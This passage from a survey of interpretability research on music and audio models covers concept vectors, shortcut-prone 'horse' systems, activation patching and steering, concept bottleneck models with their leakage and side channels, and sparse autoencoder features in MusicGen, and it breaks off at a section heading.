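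The average activations are (1, 0.9) for the women's songs and (0, 0.1) for the men's. A simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between these averages, and the normal to that boundary is their difference, (1, 0.8). The same procedure for pop gives (0.8, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98, so they point in nearly the same direction. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't reveal this overlap, because each labels all 100 songs correctly.

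If the output is instead twice the second number, it depends on pop and not on the singer, and its gradient is (0, 2) for every song. Scaled to length 1, the "female vocals" vector is about (0.78, 0.62), so the derivative along it is about 1.25 for every song. By this method, female vocals raise the output for 100% of songs, although they actually have no effect on it.

With 25 songs in each cell of the table, the vector becomes (1, 0), the derivative is zero and the share falls to 0%. If the balance is slightly off, with 26, 24, 24 and 26 songs in the cells, the vector is (1, 0.04). The derivative is then only 0.08, but the share is 100% again because it counts how many songs have a positive derivative, whatever its size. This is one reason to repeat the procedure with many samples of examples, since accidental imbalances will then point in both directions.

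A better classifier, such as logistic regression, would find the right vector in this example, because the number for the singer has no noise. In a real network that signal is noisy, so a classifier gains accuracy by also using anything correlated with it.

### "Horses"

Music researchers had run into the same problem with whole systems. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) calls a music system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem that it isn't solving. The term refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from his questioners.

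In *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, Sturm (2014) examined GTZAN, a genre recognition dataset of 1,000 music excerpts in ten genres that about 100 published studies had used. Apart from his own papers, he found only five with any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts. GTZAN contains duplicates and wrong labels, and its excerpts come from at most 329 artists. About a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley, so a system can do well on reggae by recognising his voice or the sound of his records.

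Sturm divided the collection so that no artist appeared in both the training and test songs. Accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points, depending on the system. One system that had clearly beaten simple baselines was now no better than some of them. Another system's F-measure for blues fell by 62 points when he also removed the duplicates. Recognising a genre in unfamiliar artists is harder in any case, and the new split left fewer artists to learn from, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with systems relying on cues unrelated to genre. But the fall varied so much between systems that the old scores could not be used even to rank them.

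He also calculated that a perfect system could score as low as 94.8% on GTZAN because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Six published approaches scored close to that figure, and he traced all six scores to faulty evaluations.

*On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, which Sturm co-wrote, went further by altering the recordings. It tested three systems on "vocals", which is about as objective as a tag can be, using labels the researchers had corrected by listening. They split a recording into 96 frequency bands, turned down a random selection of them by up to 20 decibels, and recombined them all. Like an equaliser, this changes the tone but leaves the singing in place. When 152 listeners judged whether there was singing, they were right about 98% of the time, and the filtering made no significant difference.

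The researchers then searched for filters that changed the labels each system gave. Filtering songs that a system had labelled correctly reduced its score to no better than guessing, and filtering songs it had labelled wrongly raised its F-measure to between 0.89 and 1. They could make any of the systems perform significantly better than any other.

The researchers chose filters knowing the right answers, so this adversarial search doesn't measure how often ordinary differences in sound would cause mistakes. But it shows that the systems' answers depended on something an equaliser can change without affecting the singing. The study did not identify what that was, but it gives loudness as an example of how this could happen. If every song with vocals in a collection were loud and every other song quiet, a loudness meter could identify the songs with vocals perfectly.

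### Current models without the music

Those systems are more than ten years old. Current models represent sound much better, but they can still get high scores for reasons unrelated to the music. *HumMusQA* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions that people wrote about recordings, then replaces the recordings with noise or silence. A model that guessed would get about 25% of the questions right.

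| Model | Real recording | Noise | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9% | 37.8% | 39.8% |

Each model keeps roughly half of its advantage over guessing when there is no music. The models can probably infer likely answers from the wording of the questions, as Qwen2-Audio did with distorted guitars. The recording adds 16 to 18 points, but a score of 64% overstates how well a model uses it.

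*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) tests whether SongEval, a widely used model that rates music on five aesthetic dimensions, uses genre as a shortcut. It starts from correlations between genre and rating in the training data, then checks the model's ratings on test sets with equal numbers of songs from each genre. Ratings could still differ between genres on these sets because one genre's sample has better songs, so the study also compares SongEval's ratings with people's preferences between pairs of songs. It does this separately for pairs from different genres and pairs from the same genre, where genre cannot help the model predict which song people prefer.

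### Singers and genres in music embeddings

Gebhardt and colleagues used concept activation vectors to test whether music embeddings associate genres with the singer's gender or language. They studied MERT, Whisper, MuQ (trained on audio alone) and MuQ-MuLan (also trained on text). The concepts were female vocals, male vocals and seven languages. The data were about 22,000 thirty-second song previews with information about the singer, plus 251 playlist tracks added to fill gaps.

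To keep the concept vectors from picking up genre, the researchers used equal numbers of songs with and without the concept within each genre, with at most 50 of each for training. The same balancing worked in the example of female vocals and pop, but it can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Gebhardt and colleagues mention that jazz with female singers may differ from jazz with male singers in timbre or arrangement, and a vector could still capture those differences.

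They also had to change the method, because an embedding model has no genre score or similar output to take the derivative of. Instead, they measured the fraction of each genre's test songs that fell on the concept's side of the boundary. Half the test songs in each genre had the concept, so an unbiased vector should score 0.5. They repeated this with 500 vectors, each trained on a random quarter of the training songs.

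For female vocals, MERT scored well below 0.5 on metal, rock and hip-hop, and above 0.5 on electronic music, R&B and soul, which matches common stereotypes. Classical music had MERT's second-lowest score but scored above 0.5 in the other three models. MuQ-MuLan's scores followed the same general pattern as MuQ's but were much further from 0.5, which Gebhardt and colleagues attribute to cultural associations in the text it was trained on. For Portuguese, Whisper's scores were close to 0.5 in most genres. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that a model trained to transcribe speech represents language separately from musical style.

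Some of these comparisons are uncertain because of how the score works. With equal numbers of women and men, a vector that identified every singer correctly would score exactly 0.5 in every genre. If metal scores 0.3, the vector must have missed women more often than it mistook men for women. The score therefore measures the imbalance between these two kinds of mistake, which can be larger when a vector makes more mistakes. Whisper's Portuguese vectors were almost perfectly accurate, so their scores had to be near 0.5. MuQ-MuLan's vectors for female vocals were the least accurate of the four models', which could account for some of its stronger scores. The 500 vectors were also tested on the same songs, so a statistically significant result might not hold for a different set of songs.

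A further experiment comes closer to showing an effect on a decision. Gebhardt and colleagues trained a hip-hop vector on MuQ-MuLan's embeddings with equal numbers of male and female singers, and used it to rank a similarly balanced set of songs. Men were still overrepresented in the top half. The researchers then mixed in the female-vocals vector:

adjusted vector = (1 − λ) × hip-hop + λ × female vocals

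As λ increased, the share of men in the top half fell almost linearly. Many of the songs labelled "male" that stayed near the top actually had female singers, which suggests that the vector captures the voice. Adding the vector to the ranking formula was bound to favour songs with female vocals, so the adjustment doesn't show how MuQ-MuLan works. The original ranking is more informative because it shows that a hip-hop classifier built on these embeddings can favour men even after careful balancing.

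### Changing the activations

Because music generators produce an output, researchers can change an activation and see how the music changes. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) studies Aria, a model that generates notes rather than audio. The researchers gave Aria Bach chorales cut off just before the end of a phrase, where the harmony usually moves from a tense chord, the dominant, to the home chord, the tonic.

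They first lowered one note of the dominant by a semitone, which reduced the share of endings on the tonic from 87.5% to 51.4% in major-key chorales. They then used *activation patching*, running Aria on the original and copying in the activations from the edited version, one layer at a time, at the last position before the ending. Because the two versions differ by a single note, any effect must come from that note. Patching any of the first six layers had little effect, but the effect grew from about the seventh onwards. Some of that growth is inevitable because the last layer's activations at that position fully determine what the model predicts next, so the informative result is how early the effect begins.

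Silberschein and colleagues also trained linear probes for mode (major or minor) and for key. The mode probe reached 82.1%. They give chance as 50%, but note that the classes may be unbalanced, in which case always answering "major" would do better than that. The key probe reached 65.5%, where guessing among 18 keys gives 5.6%. To find out whether Aria uses these directions, they added them to the activations while the model was generating:

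new h = h + αv

Here v is the difference between the probe's weights for two labels, scaled to the typical length of an activation vector. An α of 0.1 therefore shifts the activation by 10% of that length.

Pushing the model from a major key towards the minor key with the same home note, such as from C major to C minor, made 57% of phrases end on the minor key's home chord. The figure was 32% when pushing towards the minor key with the same set of notes, such as from C major to A minor. Musical quality stayed close to normal by most measures. Pushing along the mode direction also reduced endings on the major home chord, from 110 to 58, but the new endings were spread over many chords.

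A probe can tell major from minor fairly well, but pushing the network along the direction it finds doesn't turn major into minor. Pushing along the direction from C major to C minor does, even though "mode" names the same musical change. An inspector who had only the probes would have picked the mode direction because its accuracy was higher. The scattered endings could even come from disturbing the network at all, rather than from the mode direction in particular. A random push of the same size would help settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

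The results for musical key also show how directions can overlap. The probe often confused C major with A minor, which has the same notes, but rarely with C minor. Merging each pair of keys that share their notes into one class raised accuracy to 83.4%. Steering between the keys in such a pair was also harder and required a stronger intervention across several layers. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) addresses such overlap by separating correlated directions before adding them to a generator's activations.

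*Harmonic Circuit* (2026) controls for the general disturbance caused by cutting connections in a model. It identifies the connections between notes that seem to carry a chord progression through the model, cuts them all, and measures how this affects the prediction of the final home note. It then cuts the same number of connections at random. If the random cuts did as much damage, the chosen connections would have no special role.

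Other researchers have intervened on audio generators. *SMITIN* (2024) trains a probe on each of MusicGen's attention heads, which combine information from different moments, and uses the probes to adjust the music as the model generates it. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) patches activations between pairs of prompts that differ in vocals, tempo, mood, instruments or genre, to find the layers that affect these attributes. Changing only those layers controlled the music better than changing all of them.

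### Readable but unused

The clearest evidence that a model can represent a concept without using it comes from speech. Peng and Nuchged tested whether models could tell a question from a statement, or recognise an emotion, when only the speaker's tone differed. For each model and task, they measured how well the late layers separated the categories. They then placed the model's answers on a scale between its performance with only a transcript and its performance with a transcript that also stated the tone.

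In seven of eleven combinations, probes found information in the model's activations that its answers only partly reflected. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the text indicated otherwise. In a control with shuffled labels, the probes found almost no information, so their success was not due to their own capacity.

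Peng and Nuchged also added the direction for each category to the activations. This shifted the answers the expected way in all eighteen combinations they tried, including DeSTA2.5 on questions. Pushing the activations along a direction can therefore change a model's output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Strong pushes raised one model's recognition of angry speech from 37% to 100%, but in general they also made models label some recordings as having the target emotion or intonation when they didn't. To show that a concept normally affects the output, a researcher has to remove or replace it in an ordinary run and see the output change.

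### When a causal claim is justified

Researchers who use probes can fairly reply that these objections apply only to probes used alone. Peng and Nuchged argue that their interventions make it very unlikely that the signal is a by-product that later layers can't use. Silberschein and colleagues can make a stronger claim about Aria, because they changed a note, traced its effect through the layers and then redirected the endings to chords that music theory predicts.

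For "female vocals", a convincing test might start with recordings of a man and a woman singing the same song over the same backing track. A researcher would run the model on both, patch the difference in its activations from one run into the other, and check that the output changes as it does between the real recordings. Random changes of the same size, and the vectors for other concepts, should affect the output much less. If the test gave these results, it would be reasonable to say that the model uses the singer's voice, at least for songs like those in the test.

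Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers run such tests. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* says that studies of music models have mainly used probe performance to judge what the models represent. *Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data* (2025), which trains probes on clean audio and tests them on noisy versions, calls robustness to such changes "often overlooked". In Sturm's survey of genre recognition, 91% of the studies with experiments compared predicted labels with given ones. This design can't reveal whether a system relies on cues unrelated to genre unless the researcher also controls what else differs between the genres.

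Interventions are becoming more common. Silberschein and colleagues cite eight earlier studies, all from 2024 or later, that changed or steered the activations of music generators. One of them, by Ma and Xia, addresses whether concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. According to *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), Ma and Xia found that chords and pitches become easier to detect in MusicGen's deeper layers but may not be linearly separable without further intervention. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) extends steering to concepts from music theory and varies the steering over time.

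These studies are about generators. The models used for tagging and retrieval output only an embedding, and someone then builds a recommender or classifier on top of it. One such system could use the singer's gender while another built on the same embedding does not, so an inspector has to test each complete system.

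## Can a model be made to decide only through named concepts?

Instead of checking afterwards whether a model uses a concept, a designer can build one whose decision has nothing else to go on. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this design, which researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009 before ordinary neural networks overtook it. A concept predictor g turns the input x into one score for each named concept, and a decision rule f turns the scores into an output:

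output = f(g(x))

The rule f never receives x, so all its information about the input comes from the scores.

Suppose g gives a recording 0.8 for "minorness" and 0.5 for "melodiousness", and f is

sadness = 0.1 + 0.5 × minorness + 0.2 × melodiousness

The model predicts a sadness of 0.6. A musician hears that the piece is in a major key and changes the minorness score to 0.1. The prediction falls to 0.25, and the whole drop comes from that score (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). Researchers call such a correction a *concept intervention*. It shows how the model responds to a score, not whether a more minor harmony would make listeners find the music sadder.

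### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right output. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- *Independent* training fits g to people's concept labels and fits f to predict the output from those same labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g predicts.
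- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising (output error) + λ × (concept error). A small λ lets the scores drift from people's labels when that improves the output.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten features such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: share misidentified |
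|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The x-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use those ten features to assign the grade. On the birds, independent training lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and joint training by 2.4.

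To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent version did best because its f had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse after corrections because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, which Koh and colleagues could not explain. This is a drawback, since the weighted sum is much easier to read. Their bird results are optimistic because they assume that the expert never makes mistakes and that all members of a species look alike.

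### Emotion in film music

A music version had appeared a year earlier in *Towards Explainable Music Emotion Recognition* (Chowdhury, Vall and colleagues, 2019). It predicted emotion through seven *mid-level perceptual features*, which are qualities that most listeners can hear without knowing music theory. The features were melodiousness, articulation (how staccato the playing is), rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance, tonal stability and minorness.

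The ratings came from an existing collection of 5,000 excerpts, each about 15 seconds long. Annotators who had passed a musical test compared excerpts in pairs, guided by everyday questions. To judge rhythmic stability, for example, they imagined marching to each excerpt and chose the easier one. For 360 of the excerpts, all from film soundtracks, experts had also rated eight emotional qualities, including anger, sadness and tension.

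Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to predict the seven features from a spectrogram, then predict each emotion from a weighted sum of those features. They compared it with an almost identical network that predicted the emotions directly from the audio. The scores below are correlations with the experts' emotion ratings, and the average is over all eight emotions.

| Emotion predicted from | Average | Anger | Happiness | Sadness |
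|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio directly | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Predicted features, parts trained in sequence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Predicted features, parts trained jointly | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| People's ratings of the features | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The joint version lost only 0.01 on average. The loss was largest for anger, so the seven features probably omit something that makes music sound angry. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the list has no term for perceived speed.

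Because f is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its score. The researchers illustrated this with two excerpts that had similar predicted emotions but very different features: a saxophone playing a winding chromatic line and an orchestra playing a strict staccato passage. The model rated both as fairly tense. For the orchestra, more of the tension came from minorness and articulation than for the saxophone, and the steady rhythm offset more of it. This breakdown fits the music, and a model that predicts emotion directly from audio would not have provided it.

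However, the explanation is only as good as the scores. In the joint model, predicted articulation had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings, but predicted rhythmic stability had a correlation of only 0.34. When predicted tension drops because of a higher score for rhythmic stability, that score only loosely matches how steady people find the rhythm. The weights also need careful interpretation, because each one depends on what the other six features already account for. For this reason, the weight connecting dissonance to tension has the opposite sign from the correlation between them in the data.

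Later work kept the approach. *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities* (2021) describes a joint model that learned the features and the emotions from two separate datasets, so recordings no longer needed both kinds of rating. In *On Perceived Emotion in Expressive Piano Performance* (2021), mid-level features were the most robust of three sets of audio features for predicting how emotion varies between performances. The 2019 study had only a small loss of accuracy and gave plausible explanations, but neither result establishes that each score reflects only the concept it is named after, and the study did not test this. Research on that problem has mostly used images and artificial data.

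### Leakage

Suppose a recommender has a single concept score, "acoustic". Its catalogue has 1,000 songs, all acoustic, and 500 of them are by one famous artist whose songs users always play. They never play the others. During joint training, g learns to give the famous artist's songs 0.62 and everyone else's 0.60. The rule f learns to recommend a song when

100 × acoustic − 61 > 0

This gives +1 for the famous artist and −1 for everyone else, so the model recommends an artist. But f appears to reward acoustic music, and g is right about every song because any score above 0.5 counts as "yes". If an inspector corrects all the scores to 1, the model will recommend the whole catalogue.

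Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Training encourages this because scores of 0.60 and 0.62 are almost equally good answers to "is this acoustic?", but the difference between them is very useful for predicting what people play.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models for the x-ray task with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a rule that received the concept's true value. With the tenth concept, the rule's typical error was 0.80, while the jointly trained model's was 0.44, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The joint model cannot have achieved this accuracy from the concept alone, because even the true value gives a much larger error. Whichever concept they chose, the joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50. Models trained independently or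 sequentially did about as badly as the rule, which suggests that leakage comes from training the concept predictor g on the final task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name, even when the concept model g is trained separately from the classifier f. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained g to answer "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The correct answer to both questions was always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

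The scores leaked because they are degrees of confidence. An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, so the score reflects where the image lies relative to the others. In a music model, a score for "tenor saxophone" could similarly differ between a flute and a drum kit, even though neither is a saxophone. Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries between images, leaked in the same way, and that using more of them increased the leakage.

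Joint training leaks more when the vocabulary has gaps. In another experiment, the output was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two. If both are true the answer is yes, if neither is true it is no, and if only one is true it depends on the missing concept. Predictions based only on the true values of the two concepts can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999 because its two scores also contained information about the third concept, which either score alone could predict with an AUC of about 0.75.

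### Measuring it

Leakage doesn't make a model less accurate, so ordinary testing won't reveal it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it in bits, as the information that the predicted scores ĉ give about the output y once the true concepts c are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains. In the recommender example, knowing that a song is acoustic leaves a 50-50 guess about whether people will play it, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that its score is 0.62 leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

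*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical version. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and treats any advantage for the predicted ones as leakage. The film-music figures allow a similar but rough comparison. For anger, the features that the network predicted had a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' ratings when its parts were trained in sequence, compared with 0.65 for people's own ratings of the same features. The predicted scores may therefore contain information about anger that the feature names don't describe. But people's ratings are noisy, and a network can smooth out some of the noise, which could also explain the difference. For happiness and sadness, people's ratings of the features had a much higher correlation with the experts' ratings than the network's predictions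 did.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. In the example, 0.60 and 0.62 both become 1, so the information about the artist is lost. Rounding also discards legitimate distinctions, such as the difference between a slightly gritty voice and a very gritty one. It is less reliable when there are many concepts, because ten yes-or-no scores can form 1,024 patterns, and f may learn to use patterns in g's mistakes. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images.

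Independent training prevents f from learning what 0.62 signifies, because f is trained only on people's labels. In the bird task, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. It also remains unclear what g responds to. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph affected the "wing pattern" score and found that the whole bird did, even with independent training, though they warn that such maps may be unreliable.

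A test by Koh and colleagues gives better evidence. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the background helps less in predicting attributes than in predicting species. The bottleneck models relied less on the background but still used it.

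A third approach changes the training objective. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), training a score to predict a concept does not require it to encode only that concept, so the objective should penalise any other information the score encodes. Making the scores uncorrelated with one another is not enough, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried a method that decorrelates the scores, they could still predict each concept from the parts of the model assigned to the others.

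### Side channels

If a vocabulary has gaps, removing leakage exposes them and accuracy falls. Many designers therefore add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed numbers z that the model computes from the input and passes to f with the concept scores:

output = f(ĉ, z)

Accuracy recovers because z can contain whatever the list lacks. The genre model that received raw acoustic features alongside estimated attributes worked this way. But z can also duplicate the named concepts or replace them entirely, and then correcting a score may have little effect. For example, if z also encodes that a piece sounds minor, changing the minorness score leaves that information in z unchanged.

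Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance by replacing the side channel, z, with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Their score is the percentage of the model's answers that stay the same. On photographs of faces and on pairs of handwritten digits, several leading designs scored low when trained only for accuracy. This happened even when the task was to add the two digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which made the side channel unnecessary.

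Adding a training penalty for every difference between the two modes raised the scores but often lowered accuracy. The drop was small for a model that judged whether a face looked young, which was right 84.94% of the time without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted many of that model's largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

A simple f can need a side channel even if the vocabulary is complete. For example, no weighted sum of "live" and "acoustic" can pick out songs that are one but not both, but a weighted sum works if a side channel supplies "live and not acoustic" as an extra input. In the digit task, only models with more flexible rules were accurate while ignoring the side channel. An inspector may therefore have to choose between a rule she can read and a guarantee that the model uses only named concepts.

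Debot and Marra's proposed score assumes that the concepts themselves don't leak. Penalizing the side channel could make leakage more likely, because during joint training the missing information may move into the concept scores, where it is harder to notice. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead slows the side channel's learning by randomly disabling parts of it during training. At a disabling rate of 10%, its models stopped relying mainly on concepts once about 40% of the vocabulary was missing.

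### Language models with built-in concepts

Until recently, concept bottleneck models used short lists of concepts and were built for narrow tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to build concepts into a general language model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. The model has eight billion parameters and a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts, hundreds of times longer than MGPHot's. About 33,600 of the concepts describe subject matter, and most of the rest describe tone.

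This list was machine-generated. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups. A smaller model then applied the labels to about 11 billion passages for training.

To check the names, the researchers showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. These results support the names more than the labelling, because the annotators judged word lists, and a well-named concept can still be assigned to the wrong passages.

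Steerling computes an internal vector h at each position in a text and splits it into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learned about 100,000 unnamed concepts without labels. Its final layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts, and an inspector can see how much the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive".

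However, the remainder is whatever the first two parts leave out, so in normal use the three add up to the original h, and the final layer receives everything it would have received without the concepts. The split shows what each part contributes, but it doesn't restrict the model to named concepts, whereas the design of Koh and colleagues does. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder in smaller models but kept it because the models lost too much ability. In Steerling, named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the contributions by size. That figure doesn't measure how much of the output depends on the named concepts alone, the only part an inspector can read.

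Steerling scores within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concept module changed performance slightly, and the effect did not grow with scale. Both results are for models that keep their side channels, so they provide little evidence about how much a strict bottleneck would reduce performance.

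The evidence on interventions is mixed. The researchers pushed a late checkpoint from the first stage of training towards each of 72 concepts by adding that concept's vector to the model's activations. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
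| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more than asking for it did, but the writing was much worse. Madsen and colleagues concluded that this checkpoint could not be steered reliably and attributed this to the absence of steering during training. Unlike correcting a concept score, adding the vector changes activations in earlier layers, and the change can spread to all three parts of h. Late in this stage, the named and unnamed parts had begun to overlap more, which makes it harder to change one without the other.

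Other recent designs use language models to avoid fixed concept lists or fixed decision rules. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has an existing model describe an image in several captions, then trains a classifier that reads only the captions. The captioning model isn't trained on the task, so nothing pushes it to encode the answer covertly in its wording, though its captions may still omit details the classifier needs. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model makes the decision from the concepts, and a person can correct, add or remove concepts in ordinary words, which allows richer interventions than editing a number. But f is then a large neural network, and the inspector can no longer read the rule that connects the concepts to the decision.

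### Compared with a probe

A bottleneck gives an inspector more than a probe does, provided it is strict. Koh and colleagues also trained probes on their ordinary networks, and these got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the x-ray features, the probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The larger advantage is that an inspector can change a score in a bottleneck and know that any change in the output came through f, whereas with a probe she first has to find out whether the model uses the concept at all.

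Someone inspecting the model can't assume that a concept score means what its name says. In a jointly trained model, the "acoustic" score may affect the decision and yet represent a particular artist. Training the concept predictor and the classifier independently, with yes-or-no scores and no side channel, gives the strongest guarantee, but the bird and language results suggest that this will often reduce accuracy more than developers will accept.

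None of this helps much with a model that someone else has already trained. An inspector could train probes for MGPHot's 58 attributes on an embedding such as MERT's and build a recommender that uses only the probes' scores. She could trace and correct the decisions made through this bottleneck, but it would explain only her new recommender.

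## Do the features found inside a model match human words?

The methods described so far start with a list of terms and look for them in a model, or build a model around them. A *sparse autoencoder* instead breaks a model's activations into recurring patterns, called features, which people then try to name. Because the autoencoder learns without labels, a close match between its features and musicians' vocabulary would be better evidence for that vocabulary than a successful probe, which learns from labels.

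### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy another model's activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary. It processes an activation vector x in three steps:

1. The *encoder* gives every feature in the dictionary a score, h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). ReLU turns negative scores into zeros.
2. A *sparsity rule* removes most of the scores. In the common TopK version, the k largest stay and the rest become zero, which leaves a mostly empty list z.
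3. The *decoder* adds up the surviving features, x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the model's activation space, and the feature's score in z sets how much of that direction to add.

Training reduces the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy. The basic version has no limit k and instead penalises the total of the scores:

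loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the scores)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. It also makes the remaining scores too small, which is one reason researchers moved to TopK.

The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers. For a vector of 512 numbers, it might have 4,096 features, ten of which are active for a given clip. Researchers hope that each feature will then have a single meaning, such as "distorted guitar", but the loss only rewards an accurate copy of x made from few features, whether or not a person would recognise them.

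### Naming the features of a music generator

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. *AR&D* (2026) automates this for language models that accept audio, by captioning a feature's most representative clips and summarising the captions. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits linear maps from the features to pitch, amplitude and a simple measure of timbre, instead of naming the features.

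*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* is the largest attempt to name features in music. The researchers ran about 160,000 clips, most of them around ten seconds long, through a small and a large version of MusicGen. They trained autoencoders on five layers of each version, with several dictionary sizes and values of k. They kept only features active in 1% to 25% of the test tracks, since a feature that is nearly always or nearly never active is hard to interpret.

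This left 4,697 features. All but 170 came from the large model, and one autoencoder on an early layer of that model produced 2,344. There are fewer distinct concepts than features, because different autoencoders sometimes found the same concept. For example, three autoencoders found a feature for distorted rock in the same layer.

Two kinds of software generated labels for each feature from the ten clips that activated it most. Google's Gemini analyzed the audio and described what the clips had in common, while classifiers from Essentia, a music-analysis library, assigned tags from fixed lists. Eighty participants each heard three clips per feature, picked the best proposed label and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's descriptions.

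Some features matched standard terms, including taiko drums, hardstyle techno, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others responded to a consistent sound that has no standard term. One responded to a single sustained note on any instrument, one to bell-like sounds that waver, and one to pop-ballad piano with the rigid timing and even loudness of computer playback.

The study doesn't count the features in each group, so it doesn't show what share of them musical vocabulary covers. The listening test can't show this either, because participants had to choose one of the labels offered and Essentia can only return terms already on its lists. A feature without an established name would still have received one. People may also have been more confident in Essentia's tags because broad tags are less likely to be wrong than specific descriptions.

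The researchers also tested whether the features affect what MusicGen generates by adding a feature's direction to the activations. Depending on the autoencoder, this brought the music closer to the feature's own clips, as measured by CLAP, for 15 to 35% of the features. For the 50 features that worked best, ten listeners tried to match each feature's example clip with one of three generated clips. They chose the clip steered by the feature in 66 of 100 trials, an unsteered clip in 17, and a clip steered by a random push of the same size in 17. The comparison with random pushes makes it fairly clear that these 50 features influence the output, but they are the best of more than a thousand tested.

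### When a word matches the wrong features

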